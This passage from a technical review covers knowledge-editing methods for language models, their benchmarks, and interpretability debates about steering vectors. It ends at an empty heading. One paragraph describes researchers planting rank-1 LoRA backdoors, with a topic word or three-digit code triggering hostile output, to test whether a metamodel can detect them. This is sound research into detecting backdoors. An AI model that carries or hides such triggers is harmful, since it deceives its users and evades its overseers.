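Even the better scores overstate how well the methods work. Cheng and colleagues found that small models edited with MEMIT tended to give the inserted answer to any related question, which counts as correct whenever that answer happens to be right. MEMIT's score on Llama was stable, but possibly because the edits hardly affected these questions. After one edit, the model kept 33 per cent of the answers that should stay but added only 5 per cent of the new ones, and the figures were similar after 3,000 edits.

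In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) use a program to search a database of facts for rules and a language model to turn the rules into test questions. They score answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer. On one set of questions, ROME's score in GPT-2 Medium fell from 16.4 for edited facts to 8.7 for their supposed consequences, and the score for fine-tuning in GPT-2 Large fell from 24.6 to 0.5.

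This is weaker evidence than COMPKE's, because scores were low even for the edited facts and some of the rules aren't logically necessary. In one example, an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, and the test expects her husband to become Australian too, because spouses usually share a citizenship. Leaving his citizenship unchanged is arguably the better inference. A third editing method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the consequences, which makes it doubtful that the questions about consequences measure the effects of the edits at all.

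### What happens after many edits

A model in use would need new edits every week, each made on top of earlier ones. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for doing this on Llama-3-8B, using zsRE questions and making one edit at a time. The scores are averages of reliability (the edited question), generalisation (a rephrased version) and locality (unrelated questions), each from 0 to 1.

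| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 7,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | not reported |
| ROME | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.03 | not reported |
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| MEMOIR | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

ROME and MEMIT work almost perfectly for a single edit but fail almost completely by the hundredth. Performance on unrelated questions collapses too, so the damage extends beyond the edited facts. These results come from the paper that introduced MEMOIR, a newer method, but other experiments also show the older methods declining.

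In August 2026, Singh reported that ROME's retention of earlier edits and its locality both fell to zero within 25 edits in GPT-2 XL. ROME also collapsed in GPT-J, where MEMIT kept perfect scores at every point Singh recorded. Singh concluded that the instability comes from ROME rather than from weight editing in general.

Other results don't support that conclusion. MEMIT collapsed on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in tests by Wang and colleagues. When they edited GPT-J itself with longer texts about recent events, MEMIT's reliability fell from 0.88 after 10 edits to 0.41 after 75, and its locality fell from 0.98 to 0.14. MEMIT seems to withstand more edits than ROME in some settings, but its stability depends on the model and the kind of text.

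### Keeping updates away from stored keys

ROME and MEMIT discourage changes that affect the old keys, but they still allow them, and the small disturbances add up. AlphaEdit, by Junfeng Fang and colleagues (2025), tries to rule them out. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, explain the idea. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to protect, AlphaEdit multiplies every update $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. The edited matrix then gives the old values exactly:

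$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

To find $P$, AlphaEdit records keys from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts and computes $K_0K_0^\top$, which is much like the matrix $C$ in ROME. It keeps the directions along which this matrix is almost zero. The matrix is exactly zero along few directions, so AlphaEdit sets a threshold such as 0.01, which makes the protection only approximate.

In the earlier two-entry example, the edit moved the Space Needle, with the key $(1,0)$, from Seattle to Paris. Another Seattle landmark, with the key $(0.8,0.6)$, received 80 per cent of the change. Protecting this second key gives

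$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48\\-0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' \approx \begin{pmatrix}0&1.33\\1&-0.33\end{pmatrix},$$

if the edited key must still give exactly its new value. The Space Needle's key now gives $(0,1)$, as intended, and the other landmark's key gives $(0.8,0.6)$, as before the edit. But the key $(0,1)$, which ROME's edit had left alone, now gives $(1.33,-0.33)$. The projection has moved the side effect from a protected key to an unprotected one. Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves much more room for harmless changes.

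AlphaEdit computes $P$ once, before the first edit, so the projection doesn't protect the facts that the edits add. A separate penalty limits how much later updates disturb those facts, but it grows with every edit and makes new facts harder to store. EvoEdit, a method by Lyu and colleagues, therefore updates $P$ after each batch of edits, removing the directions that the new keys occupy. The table shows the results, in per cent, on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

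| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 47.6 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.0 | 84.1 | 38.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| EvoEdit | 98.3 | 91.2 | 63.9 |

AlphaEdit's efficacy was still 98.9 per cent after 2,000 edits. Its later score of 66.8 per cent is only about 17 points above chance, which is about 50 per cent on this test. That drop is consistent with AlphaEdit's collapse at 7,000 edits in the MEMOIR comparison. In a separate test with edits made one at a time, AlphaEdit's accuracy on the first 100 edits had fallen by 53 per cent after 2,000 edits, compared with 2 per cent for EvoEdit.

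EvoEdit also limits how many edits a model can take, because each protected key leaves less space for later ones. In the two-entry example, protecting the Space Needle's new key as well would leave no direction free, so no further edits would be possible. Keys in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 entries, so at most 14,336 directions can be at right angles to each other, and ordinary text already uses some of them. Edits with similar keys can share directions, but 10,000 unrelated facts may be close to the maximum.

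MEMOIR avoids this competition by leaving the original weights unchanged and writing new facts into a second matrix that starts at zero. Each edit can change only 4,096 of the matrix's 14,336 columns, selected by the strongest activations in the prompt. For each new prompt, MEMOIR compares the pattern of selected columns with the patterns stored from earlier edits, and it uses the second matrix only if one of them is similar enough. The average score was still 0.88 after 15,000 edits. This method is closer to looking up a fact than to rewriting a memory, and it works only if the comparison correctly identifies when an edit applies.

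### Why good scores can mislead

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) criticises two common evaluation practices that give models help they don't get from users. Researchers often supply the correct answer token by token and check only whether the model predicts each next token. If the right answer is "San Francisco", a model that would have said "Los Angeles" can still get credit for "Francisco" once it has received "San". Researchers also cut off the output where the correct answer ends, which hides whatever the model would have written next, such as a return to the old fact.

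Singh found a similar gap with WISE, an editor that stores new facts in a separate memory. A standard software package scored 141 of 147 edits to GPT-J as successful, but when the model wrote its own answers, only about 98 were correct. Singh thinks the model often did not use the separate memory while generating text.

The central decision for methods like WISE and MEMOIR is whether an edit applies to a question, and Singh argues that the usual benchmarks can't test it. For 1,689 questions from three datasets, Singh tried every available action: repeating the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved evidence, or ignoring the edits and answering from the model's own knowledge. Choosing the best action for each question gave 78.7 per cent accuracy, the same as a fixed one-line rule. Ignoring the edits was never the only correct choice, because every question asked about an edited fact. When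 Singh removed the relevant edit for half of the questions, ignoring the edits became the only correct choice for 52 of them.

A method that used an edit on every question would therefore lose nothing on these questions. This criticism does not hold for the benchmarks as a whole, because CounterFact also has specificity prompts about unedited subjects, where the right response is to ignore the edit. But those prompts test whether a method uses the edit only when it should separately from the main questions, and mostly with other subjects. A different question about the same subject is harder, such as the currency of France after an edit to its capital. RippleEdits includes such questions, and the weight editors in Singh's comparison did badly on them.

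The choice of unrelated questions can even reverse the ranking of two editing methods. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared ROME and MEMIT in GPT-2 XL. MEMIT preserved unrelated answers better than ROME on CounterFact, by 2.6 percentage points, but did worse by 7.5 points on zsRE and by 15.9 points on a third benchmark. The pattern was different in Llama-3.2-3B.

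Zhao and colleagues also set pass marks in advance for learning an edit, retaining it and leaving other answers unchanged. ROME passed the first two in all 13 settings but failed the third in every one, which an average over the three criteria would have hidden. One MEMIT setting passed all three on CounterFact, with a loss of 2.1 points on unrelated answers. On recent facts from Wikidata, both methods lost over 40 points. AlphaEdit passed all three in a sequence of eight edits, but so few edits are weak evidence about the long sequences in which it collapsed.

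### The old answer is still there

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked what happens to the old fact after an edit. They edited thousands of CounterFact facts with ROME and MEMIT, then trained a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. The training objective favoured masks that made the original answers more probable than the new ones, removed few weights and kept the model's other predictions close to the original. They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on.

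| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7 per cent of cases. The mask can't have stored the old answers to the unseen edits, because its training never included them. It might have learned which answers are common for a relation, since the training and test facts covered the same ten relations. But that would hardly restore the exact original answer in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, so most of the information must still be in the model's weights.

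ROME changes just one of the several layers that, according to Meng's tracing, help to recall a fact, so the new value only has to outweigh what the other layers still supply. Holmov and colleagues propose that an edit does this by writing an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, which attention in later layers then weights too heavily. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 87 per cent for facts edited with ROME, compared with 4.5 per cent for original facts. In Llama, both probabilities were far below 1 per cent and the difference was much less pronounced, so the evidence for an unusually strong signal is weaker there.

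They also applied the mask before editing, to see whether edits need the weights it removes. The success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. Most edits thus seem to depend on a shared set of weights, although more than a third still succeeded without it.

A second approach reverses edits without training on known old answers. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, called singular components, which can be ordered by size. Paul Youssef and colleagues found that the information from edits is concentrated in the largest components of the edited matrix, and that deleting these moves the model back towards its original answers. This undoes all the edits at once, including any that developers want to keep.

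Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, therefore shrink only some entries of those pieces. Their method needs the edited model and a list of the edits to undo, but not the original model. It first roughly estimates the original answers by deleting the largest pieces. It then learns which entries to shrink so that the model gives similar answers for the listed facts, while a penalty limits changes at tokens other than the end of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, the method preserved the edited model's answers for 74 per cent of the facts meant to stay edited, compared with 21 per cent after deleting the largest pieces entirely. Jiang and colleagues find that edits can be separated this way as long as there aren't too many.

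These results suggest that an edit often hides the old fact rather than replacing it. Holmov and colleagues think this explains why edits fail to spread to related facts, because a question that reaches the old fact by another route may bypass the edit. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on multi-step questions. A direct test would check whether wrong answers to such questions follow from the old fact, and whether applying the mask makes those answers more common.

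The fact that the original answer can be recovered helps a developer who finds a malicious edit in a model. But it is a serious problem for a developer who wants to remove a private address or dangerous instructions, because the model may still contain the information even if it no longer gives it in a test.

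## Does a successful intervention show how the model computes?

An edit can make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris while its weights still hold enough information to recover "Seattle". The edit's success therefore doesn't show how the model recalled the original answer. Similarly, if adding a vector makes a model refuse requests, the model may still rely on something else when it refuses without the vector.

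### Three claims about a direction

When researchers say that a direction represents refusal, they may be making any of three claims:

- Sufficiency: moving the activation along the direction causes refusal. Researchers test this by adding the vector.
- Necessity: refusal depends on the direction. They test this by removing the activation's component along it.
- Normal use: on ordinary inputs, the activation moves along the direction when the model refuses, and this movement contributes to the refusal. They test this by recording activations without any intervention, and then by exchanging the recorded values between inputs.

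*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network in which an intervention can succeed without showing how the network computes its output. The network receives a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$ and returns $2h_2 + h_3$, so its output always equals its input.

| Hidden unit | Normal value | Effect of adding 1 | Effect of setting it to 0 |
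|---|---|---|---|
| First | $x$ | none | none |
| Second | 0 | output rises by 2 | none |
| Third | $x$ | output rises by 1 | output becomes 0 |

Only the third unit passes every test. Steering works best on the second unit, but the network never uses it, and a probe could read $x$ perfectly from the first unit even though nothing depends on that unit.

Removing part of a model can give misleading evidence about what that part does. If a unit always had the value 5 and later layers relied on it, setting it to zero would disrupt the output even though the unit carried no information about the input. Removing a direction that the model normally uses may also leave the output intact because backup components take over.

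### The case for taking directions literally

On a realist reading, steering works because the vectors approximate directions that the model uses. Much of the evidence so far fits this view. Vectors from a base model also steer the chat model trained from it, and vectors taken from answer letters also affect ordinary text. No completely random direction matched the effect of the vector against sycophancy. The model's activation along a persona vector before it answers predicts the trait in its answer, so activations vary along these vectors even without steering.

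All three kinds of evidence support function vectors. Attention heads produce them on ordinary few-shot prompts, adding them makes the model perform the task, and removing those heads lowers accuracy. The removal test is imperfect because it removes everything those heads do, not just one direction.

The most detailed case involves a task whose mechanism researchers had already studied. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived, John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that detect the repeated name and write its position, first or second, into the residual stream. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

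Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction that carries the position signal between the two groups of heads. They found one by calculating which change to the residual stream after layer 8 most strongly shifts the later heads' attention from one name to the other. They found another with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction such that swapping its value between two prompts has the intended effect on the answer.

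They then took pairs of prompts with the names in opposite order and exchanged only the component of the residual stream along one direction. The model switched to the wrong name in 74.8 per cent of cases with the trained direction and 45.1 per cent with the calculated direction. Replacing the entire residual stream at that point made it switch in 54.8 per cent of cases. So one dimension out of 768 was enough to carry the signal, at a point between the heads known to write it and the heads known to read it.

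This is strong evidence that the model normally uses the direction. But the task is simple, the model is small, and the researchers knew where to look. Nobody has traced the mechanism behind most steering vectors in as much detail.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

ROME's developers used causal tracing to choose the layer they edit, on the assumption that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this assumption fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ the probability afterwards, an edit's success is

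$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}.$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 achieves half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5.

If the assumption were right, edits should work better at layers where tracing finds a strong effect. In layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to the layers in between changed them easily.

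Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

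Tracing helped most when the edit closely resembled it. This edit trained the weights to give the correct answer even when noise corrupted the subject. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where activations carry information, which is a different question from where a change to the weights works best, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that editing one layer can override what several others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The later finding that a mask can restore the old answers after an edit fits this explanation. Tracing may also have been useful because it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

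Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores a piece of information by editing that part of the model and seeing whether the output changes. If the edit would have worked almost anywhere in the model, its success adds little support to the claim.

### A direction that works only when someone uses it

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for edits that succeed in the wrong layer. It starts from a problem with patching along a single direction. Take a vector $v$ of length 1. To patch from input A into input B along $v$, researchers replace B's component in that direction with A's:

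$$h' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

In the tiny network, let A be the input 5 and B the input 1, so $h_A = (5,0,5)$ and $h_B = (1,0,1)$. Patching the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Now choose $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The components of A and B along it differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

$$(1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1),$$

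and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$ again. The patch works perfectly without touching the only unit that normally carries the signal. The first unit is disconnected from the output but differs between the two inputs. The second is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but never varies. Combining them turns the variation of one into a change in the other.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The MLP of layer 8 lies between the heads that write the name-position signal and those that read it, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The researchers used DAS to train a direction in the MLP's hidden activations and compared it with their direction in the residual stream. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions don't affect the output. The researchers could therefore split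 the direction into a connected part, which the matrix can pass on, and a disconnected part. They split the residual-stream direction in a corresponding way.

The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher average logit.

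| Patched component | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output is removed. Replacing the entire MLP activation, which includes this direction, doesn't push the model towards the wrong name at all. By contrast, the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when reduced to the part that can influence the output.

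A patch along one direction can also be turned into a rank-one edit like ROME's. If the patch changes the MLP's output by a vector $a$, then adding $a\,k^\top$ to the output matrix, with $k$ chosen so that $k\cdot h_B = 1$, changes the output for B by the same $a$. Such an edit could therefore activate a dormant direction in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why editing success was nearly unrelated to tracing results. It would take further evidence to show that ROME's edits usually work this way.

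### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

They first apply the test to the tiny network's third unit, which should pass. Its connected part is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of the expected 5, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

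But this depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The rescaled vector is $(0,0.89,0.45)$, the patched activation becomes $(1,1.6,1.8)$, and the output is 5, so the third unit passes the test. The combination of the first two units also passes, because its connected part lies along the same line. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so the test can't distinguish the two cases.

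Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction in the tiny network as artificial. Rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer gives the supposedly illusory direction the role of the third unit. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, and the earlier study of its attention heads gives independent reason to think that the signal bypasses the MLP.

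Wu and colleagues have a better argument, based on natural activations. In the tiny network, these always lie along the line $(x,0,x)$, which has a component along the disconnected first unit. Training doesn't force a model to keep its activations out of directions that later layers ignore, so we should expect even a direction that the model uses to have a disconnected part. Finding one therefore doesn't prove that the direction is illusory.

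They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. They had reached about 85 per cent with DAS on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

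The result for the whole MLP seems more decisive than either argument. If the layer normally passed on the position signal, replacing its entire activation should have moved the model towards the wrong name, but it didn't. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is unlikely to be common. Even then, the trained direction would show what the layer could do if someone upset the balance, not what it normally contributes.

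The problem affects steering vectors trained by gradient descent more than those computed as the average difference between two groups of activations. An average difference can't contain much of a dormant direction, because the two groups don't differ along it. In the tiny network, the difference between the activations for 5 and for 1 is $(4,0,4)$, with zero in the second unit. A trained vector has no such restriction, so it can include directions that the model never uses.

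### Can many different vectors do the same thing?

An average difference in activations can still contain parts that don't affect behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (February 2026) that behaviour can therefore never single out one steering vector.

Suppose the output depends only on the first of two coordinates. Adding $(1,0)$ or $(1,5)$ to the activation $(2,3)$ gives $(3,3)$ or $(3,8)$, and the output depends on the 3 in both cases. No test of the output can tell the two vectors apart, although they point in very different directions. For a real model, Venkatesh and Kurapath approximate the effect of a weak steering vector on the logits $o$ as

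$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha Jv,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how each logit reacts to each entry of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. All such vectors together form the null space of $J$, and each of them yields another equivalent steering vector.

The proof needs $J$ to have a null space that contains more than the zero vector, which isn't guaranteed. $J$ has a row for each of roughly 50,000 tokens and a column for each of a few thousand activation entries, so it could easily map every nonzero direction to a nonzero output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and argue that the effective number of directions is much smaller in practice. However, they count the dimensions in which activations vary noticeably, rather than measuring the effective number on $J$. They find 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B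 and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

How much activations vary along a direction is different from how much that direction affects the output. In Makelov's tiny network, the second unit never varies, yet it has the strongest effect on the output. The dimension count also comes from only 200 prompts. If each prompt supplied one activation, the activations could vary in at most 199 dimensions, whatever the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath list among their limitations that they don't establish a link between the two kinds of null space.

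The vector $v_0$ would also have to work for every prompt, and $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. In two dimensions, for example, if the output depends only on the first coordinate for one prompt and only on the second for another, the two null spaces share only the zero vector. A weaker version of the argument can still hold. If adding some direction barely changes the output on any ordinary prompt, two vectors that differ by that direction are indistinguishable in practice.

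### How well the experiments support the argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered the two models towards five traits, such as formality and sentiment, and scored the answers with automatic classifiers. They compared the original vector $v$ with $v$ plus a random vector at right angles to it. They report the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. The average $d$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

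In this test, the random vector had a length of 1, while $v$ was the average difference at its original length. If $v$ has a length of 10, the sum of the two has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with $v$, so it is nearly the same vector. Equal results would then show only that a little noise doesn't change the effect of steering.

Another test added random vectors of the same length as $v$ to $v$ and measured how far the logits moved. In Qwen, they moved 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering with $v$ alone had moved them. In Llama, the range was 54 to 84 per cent. The random vectors are therefore clearly not in the null space.

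Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the random vector changed the logits less than replacing $v$ with an unrelated vector of the same length. For most traits in Qwen, the ratio was about 0.71, which is what geometry alone predicts. If $v$ has a length of 1, adding a vector of the same length at right angles to it moves the activation by 1, while replacing $v$ with an unrelated vector moves it by about $\sqrt{2}$. The ratio would therefore be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ even if the model reacted equally to all directions. Llama's ratios are lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, and do provide some support for the paper's claim.

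Their most surprising example compares two sentiment vectors for Llama. One is the average difference, and the other is the direction in which the activations vary most. The vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by a $d$ of only 0.19. If both vectors control sentiment, quite different directions can control it about equally well. But two vectors that do nothing would also have equal effects. The published effect sizes only compare steered answers with other steered answers, so they don't rule out that neither vector has an effect.

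The direction of greatest variation also has an arbitrary sign, so the similarity could just as well have been 0.54. If the second vector controlled sentiment, adding it with the opposite sign should reverse its effect. Comparing answers steered with each sign to unsteered answers would test this. The sample is also small for claiming that two effects are equal. With 100 test prompts per vector, a $d$ of 0.19 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to almost 0.5.

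Some results contradict the claim of equivalence. In one experiment, adding the random vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on such complex traits. But $d$ is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make it smaller.

The general warning is still sound, because behaviour alone is weak evidence for a particular direction. In the work on sycophancy, control vectors that only partly resembled the real vector had most of its effect. But researchers who can add a vector to activations can also record those activations, and the proof's definition of equivalence ignores the recordings. If natural activations never vary along the second coordinate, $(1,5)$ is a poor description of what the model does, even though it steers exactly like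 $(1,0)$.

### Following the natural activations

Researchers can use those recordings to steer only through activations like those the model produces on its own. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) does this for concepts with a known order, such as the days of the week.

The researchers ask Llama-3.1-8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and average the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. The seven averages form a loop, and the researchers fit a smooth curve, a simple case of a manifold, through them. Linear steering moves the activation from one average to another in a straight line, while manifold steering moves it along the curve.

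Suppose the loop were a circle of radius 1, with one day near $(1,0)$ and another near $(-1,0)$. Halfway along the straight line between them, the activation is $(0,0)$, which is equally far from every day and unlike the activations the model normally produces. Halfway along the curve, the activation is $(0,1)$, close to the days in between. In the experiments, manifold steering moved the model's answer through the intermediate days in order. Linear steering made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated words.

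Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities. The table shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances along this output curve, and how far steered outputs deviated from it. Each cell gives the value for the activation curve, then for the straight line.

| Concept | Correlation with output distances | Distance from natural outputs |
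|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 |

They then reversed the experiment by choosing a path of natural outputs and using optimisation to find activations that produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve of natural activations more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. They searched only within 32 of the dimensions in which natural activations vary most, which makes such a match easier to find.

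The same approach worked for an arrangement the model could only have learned from its prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and showed the model a random walk between neighbouring points. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface changed either the row or the column and largely preserved the other.

These results support the realist reading, but for a curve rather than a single direction. Manifold steering also avoids the problem with dormant directions. In the tiny network, all natural activations lie on the line $(x,0,x)$, so steering along this line never activates the second unit. But this steering always moves the first and third units together, so it can't show which of them produces the output. Similarly, steering along the curve also changes whatever else varies with the weekday in natural activations.

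The experiments used layer 28 of 32, near the output, where a close match between activations and output probabilities is less surprising than in earlier layers. They also relied on concepts with a known order and on one-word answers. Wurgaft and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether refusal or sycophancy has a similar geometry.

### Reading a direction without steering

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the examples they built it from, then check whether the model's output fits the name. Separately from testing what adding the vector does, they can ask what makes the model's activation point in that direction. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a language model trained for this purpose, called a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM).

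The MAEM receives a direction $v$ and writes a short text $x$. The original model reads this text without any intervention, and the score is the highest cosine similarity between $v$ and its activation at any token:

$$s(v,x) = \max_t\, \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

Reinforcement learning rewards the MAEM for high scores. Training doesn't require descriptions of what the directions mean. Anyone can check a text by running the original model on it.

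De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the MAEM on steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B, a kind of direction it had not been trained on. A judge model saw eight texts for each vector and chose the vector's concept from ten descriptions. The researchers compared the MAEM with two other ways of reading activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words and learns by reconstructing the activation from the description. The J-lens lists the tokens associated with an activation. The table shows how often the judge was right for average-difference vectors built from AxBench concepts and for behaviour vectors trained with BiPO.

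| Evidence shown to the judge | Average difference | BiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Best matches among 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New examples of the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

For average-difference vectors, the judge identified the concept more often from the texts that activate the vector than from the steered output. The vectors' names therefore describe what activates them as well as what they cause, as a realist would expect. For trained vectors, the judge did slightly better with the steered output than with the MAEM's texts. The judge recognised new examples almost perfectly in both groups, so the trained vectors' behaviours weren't harder to identify. This fits the suspicion that training can produce vectors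 that cause a behaviour but match the model's own activations less closely than average-difference vectors do. However, the two groups also differ in subject matter.

The input that activates a mechanism can be entirely different from the output it causes. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained rank-1 LoRA adapters as hidden backdoors. One made the model write "rage, hate, destroy" in response to "Norway". Such an adapter reads one direction and writes another, and the researchers had chosen the meaning of both. For adapters triggered by a topic word, 69 per cent of the MAEM's texts for the read direction named the trigger (using whichever sign of the direction worked better), and 85 per cent of those for the write direction contained a word from the hidden output. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the MAEM never identified it.

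A text written to activate a direction shows what can activate it, but ordinary inputs may rarely activate it. The weaker results from web text could mean that few passages activate these vectors strongly, or that a sample of 10 million tokens is too small. The MAEM also failed to activate 6.5 per cent of the sparse autoencoder features it was tested on, even with 64 attempts at each. De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a correct account of what a direction means. A text about a soldier's unopened letters might activate a vector because of the war, the grief or the letters, and researchers need several contrasting texts to find out which.

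## Do the same vectors work across formats, languages and tasks?

A text that activates a direction helps explain what the direction does in similar texts, but the model may use a different direction in other kinds of text. For example, a model can complete "hot: cold, big:", pick the opposite of "big" from four options, and do both in French. It might combine one component for "opposite" with others for the language and the answer format, or it might have learned a separate routine for each case.

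### What reuse would look like

A model that combines components needs about ten of them to handle seven relations in three formats, while a model with a separate routine for each pairing needs 21. Both could give the same answers. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related point about systematicity in 1988, as Yanaka and Yamamoto recount in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026). For example, anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that systematicity is a property of representations, so correct answers alone can't establish it.

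A computation is therefore reusable only if the same internal component supplies the relation when the wording, language or answer format changes, and when the model combines the relation with other operations. Researchers can test this by taking the component from one kind of prompt and inserting it into another. The relation should transfer, but the output should keep the new prompt's language and format. If the old language or format transfers too, the component contains more than the relation.

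### New templates and pictures

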